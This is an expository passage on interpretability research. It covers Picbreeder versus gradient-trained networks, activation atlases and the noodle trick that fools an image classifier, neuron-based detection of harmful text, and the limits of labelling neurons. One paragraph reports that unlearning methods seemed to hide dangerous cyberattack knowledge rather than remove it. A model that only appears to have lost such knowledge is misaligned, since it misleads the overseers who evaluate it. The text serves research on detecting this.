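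Akarsh Kumar and colleagues made the opposing case in 2025, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked best from random variations. Kumar and colleagues then trained networks of the same design by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. For one picture, a skull, the two kinds of network produced almost identical images, but their hidden neurons were very different. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye while the rest of the picture stayed sensible. Similar changes to the network trained by gradient descent distorted unrelated parts of the skull simultaneously.

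The example proves that two networks can agree on every output and still have very different representations. It is weaker evidence about large models. Training a network on a single picture does not favor reusable parts, whereas training on millions of photographs does, as the success of transfer learning suggests. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that their finding extends to large models.

Huh's and Kumar's results can both be right. Rotating a representation doesn't change the distances between inputs, so each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. But rotation can turn neurons that each respond to one feature into neurons that each respond to a mixture of features. Two networks could therefore get a perfect score on Huh's measure even if people could read the neurons of only one of them.

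### From reading to prediction

Reading a network is most useful when it lets people predict something they didn't already know from its test scores. One success came from activation atlases, which researchers at OpenAI and Google introduced in 2019. To make an atlas, researchers collect a layer's outputs for hundreds of thousands of inputs and arrange them on a map so that similar outputs are close together. They then average the outputs in each small area and use feature visualisation to draw what each average represents.

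OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a map of how an image network distinguishes frying pans from woks. The map showed that the network associated woks with a deeper, rounder shape, but also with noodles, a shortcut that works on ordinary photographs. The researchers predicted that noodles would mislead the network, and adding them to the corner of a picture fooled it 45 per cent of the time. Other attacks that people designed using the map worked up to 93 per cent of the time.

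The noodle trick was a prediction about pictures outside the usual test set, based on people's understanding of the network. The prediction was wrong more often than right, so knowing that the network used noodles didn't tell people how much weight they carried relative to the rest of the picture. An adversarial attack can do better without anyone understanding the network, because it uses a gradient computed through the whole network.

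Neurons in language models have begun to pass similar practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons picked by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. These methods lower the model's score on questions about the subject, but the score alone could not show whether the knowledge had been removed or only hidden. The neurons helped to show that most of the methods tested seemed to hide it.

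### Why the parts may not be enough

Nanda's other objection is that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, knowing those meanings wouldn't show how the network combines them. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The exclusive-or function is a simpler example. Someone who knows that one input means "pointed" and the other means "socks" still can't tell that the network responds only when exactly one of them is present, because that depends on the weights that combine them.

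Two inputs are easy to check, but a large model has too many combinations to check them all. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9 per cent, the increase Tigges and colleagues had reported. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, there would still be about 41 billion pairs to check.

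Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to read, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. Arora and colleagues give an example of combinations that people can follow. When Llama has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, one small set of neurons represents the step from the city to its state, and altering such sets changes the model's answer. But the researchers knew which question to ask and what the intermediate step should be. They could not have chosen a task to test for a combination that nobody had thought of.
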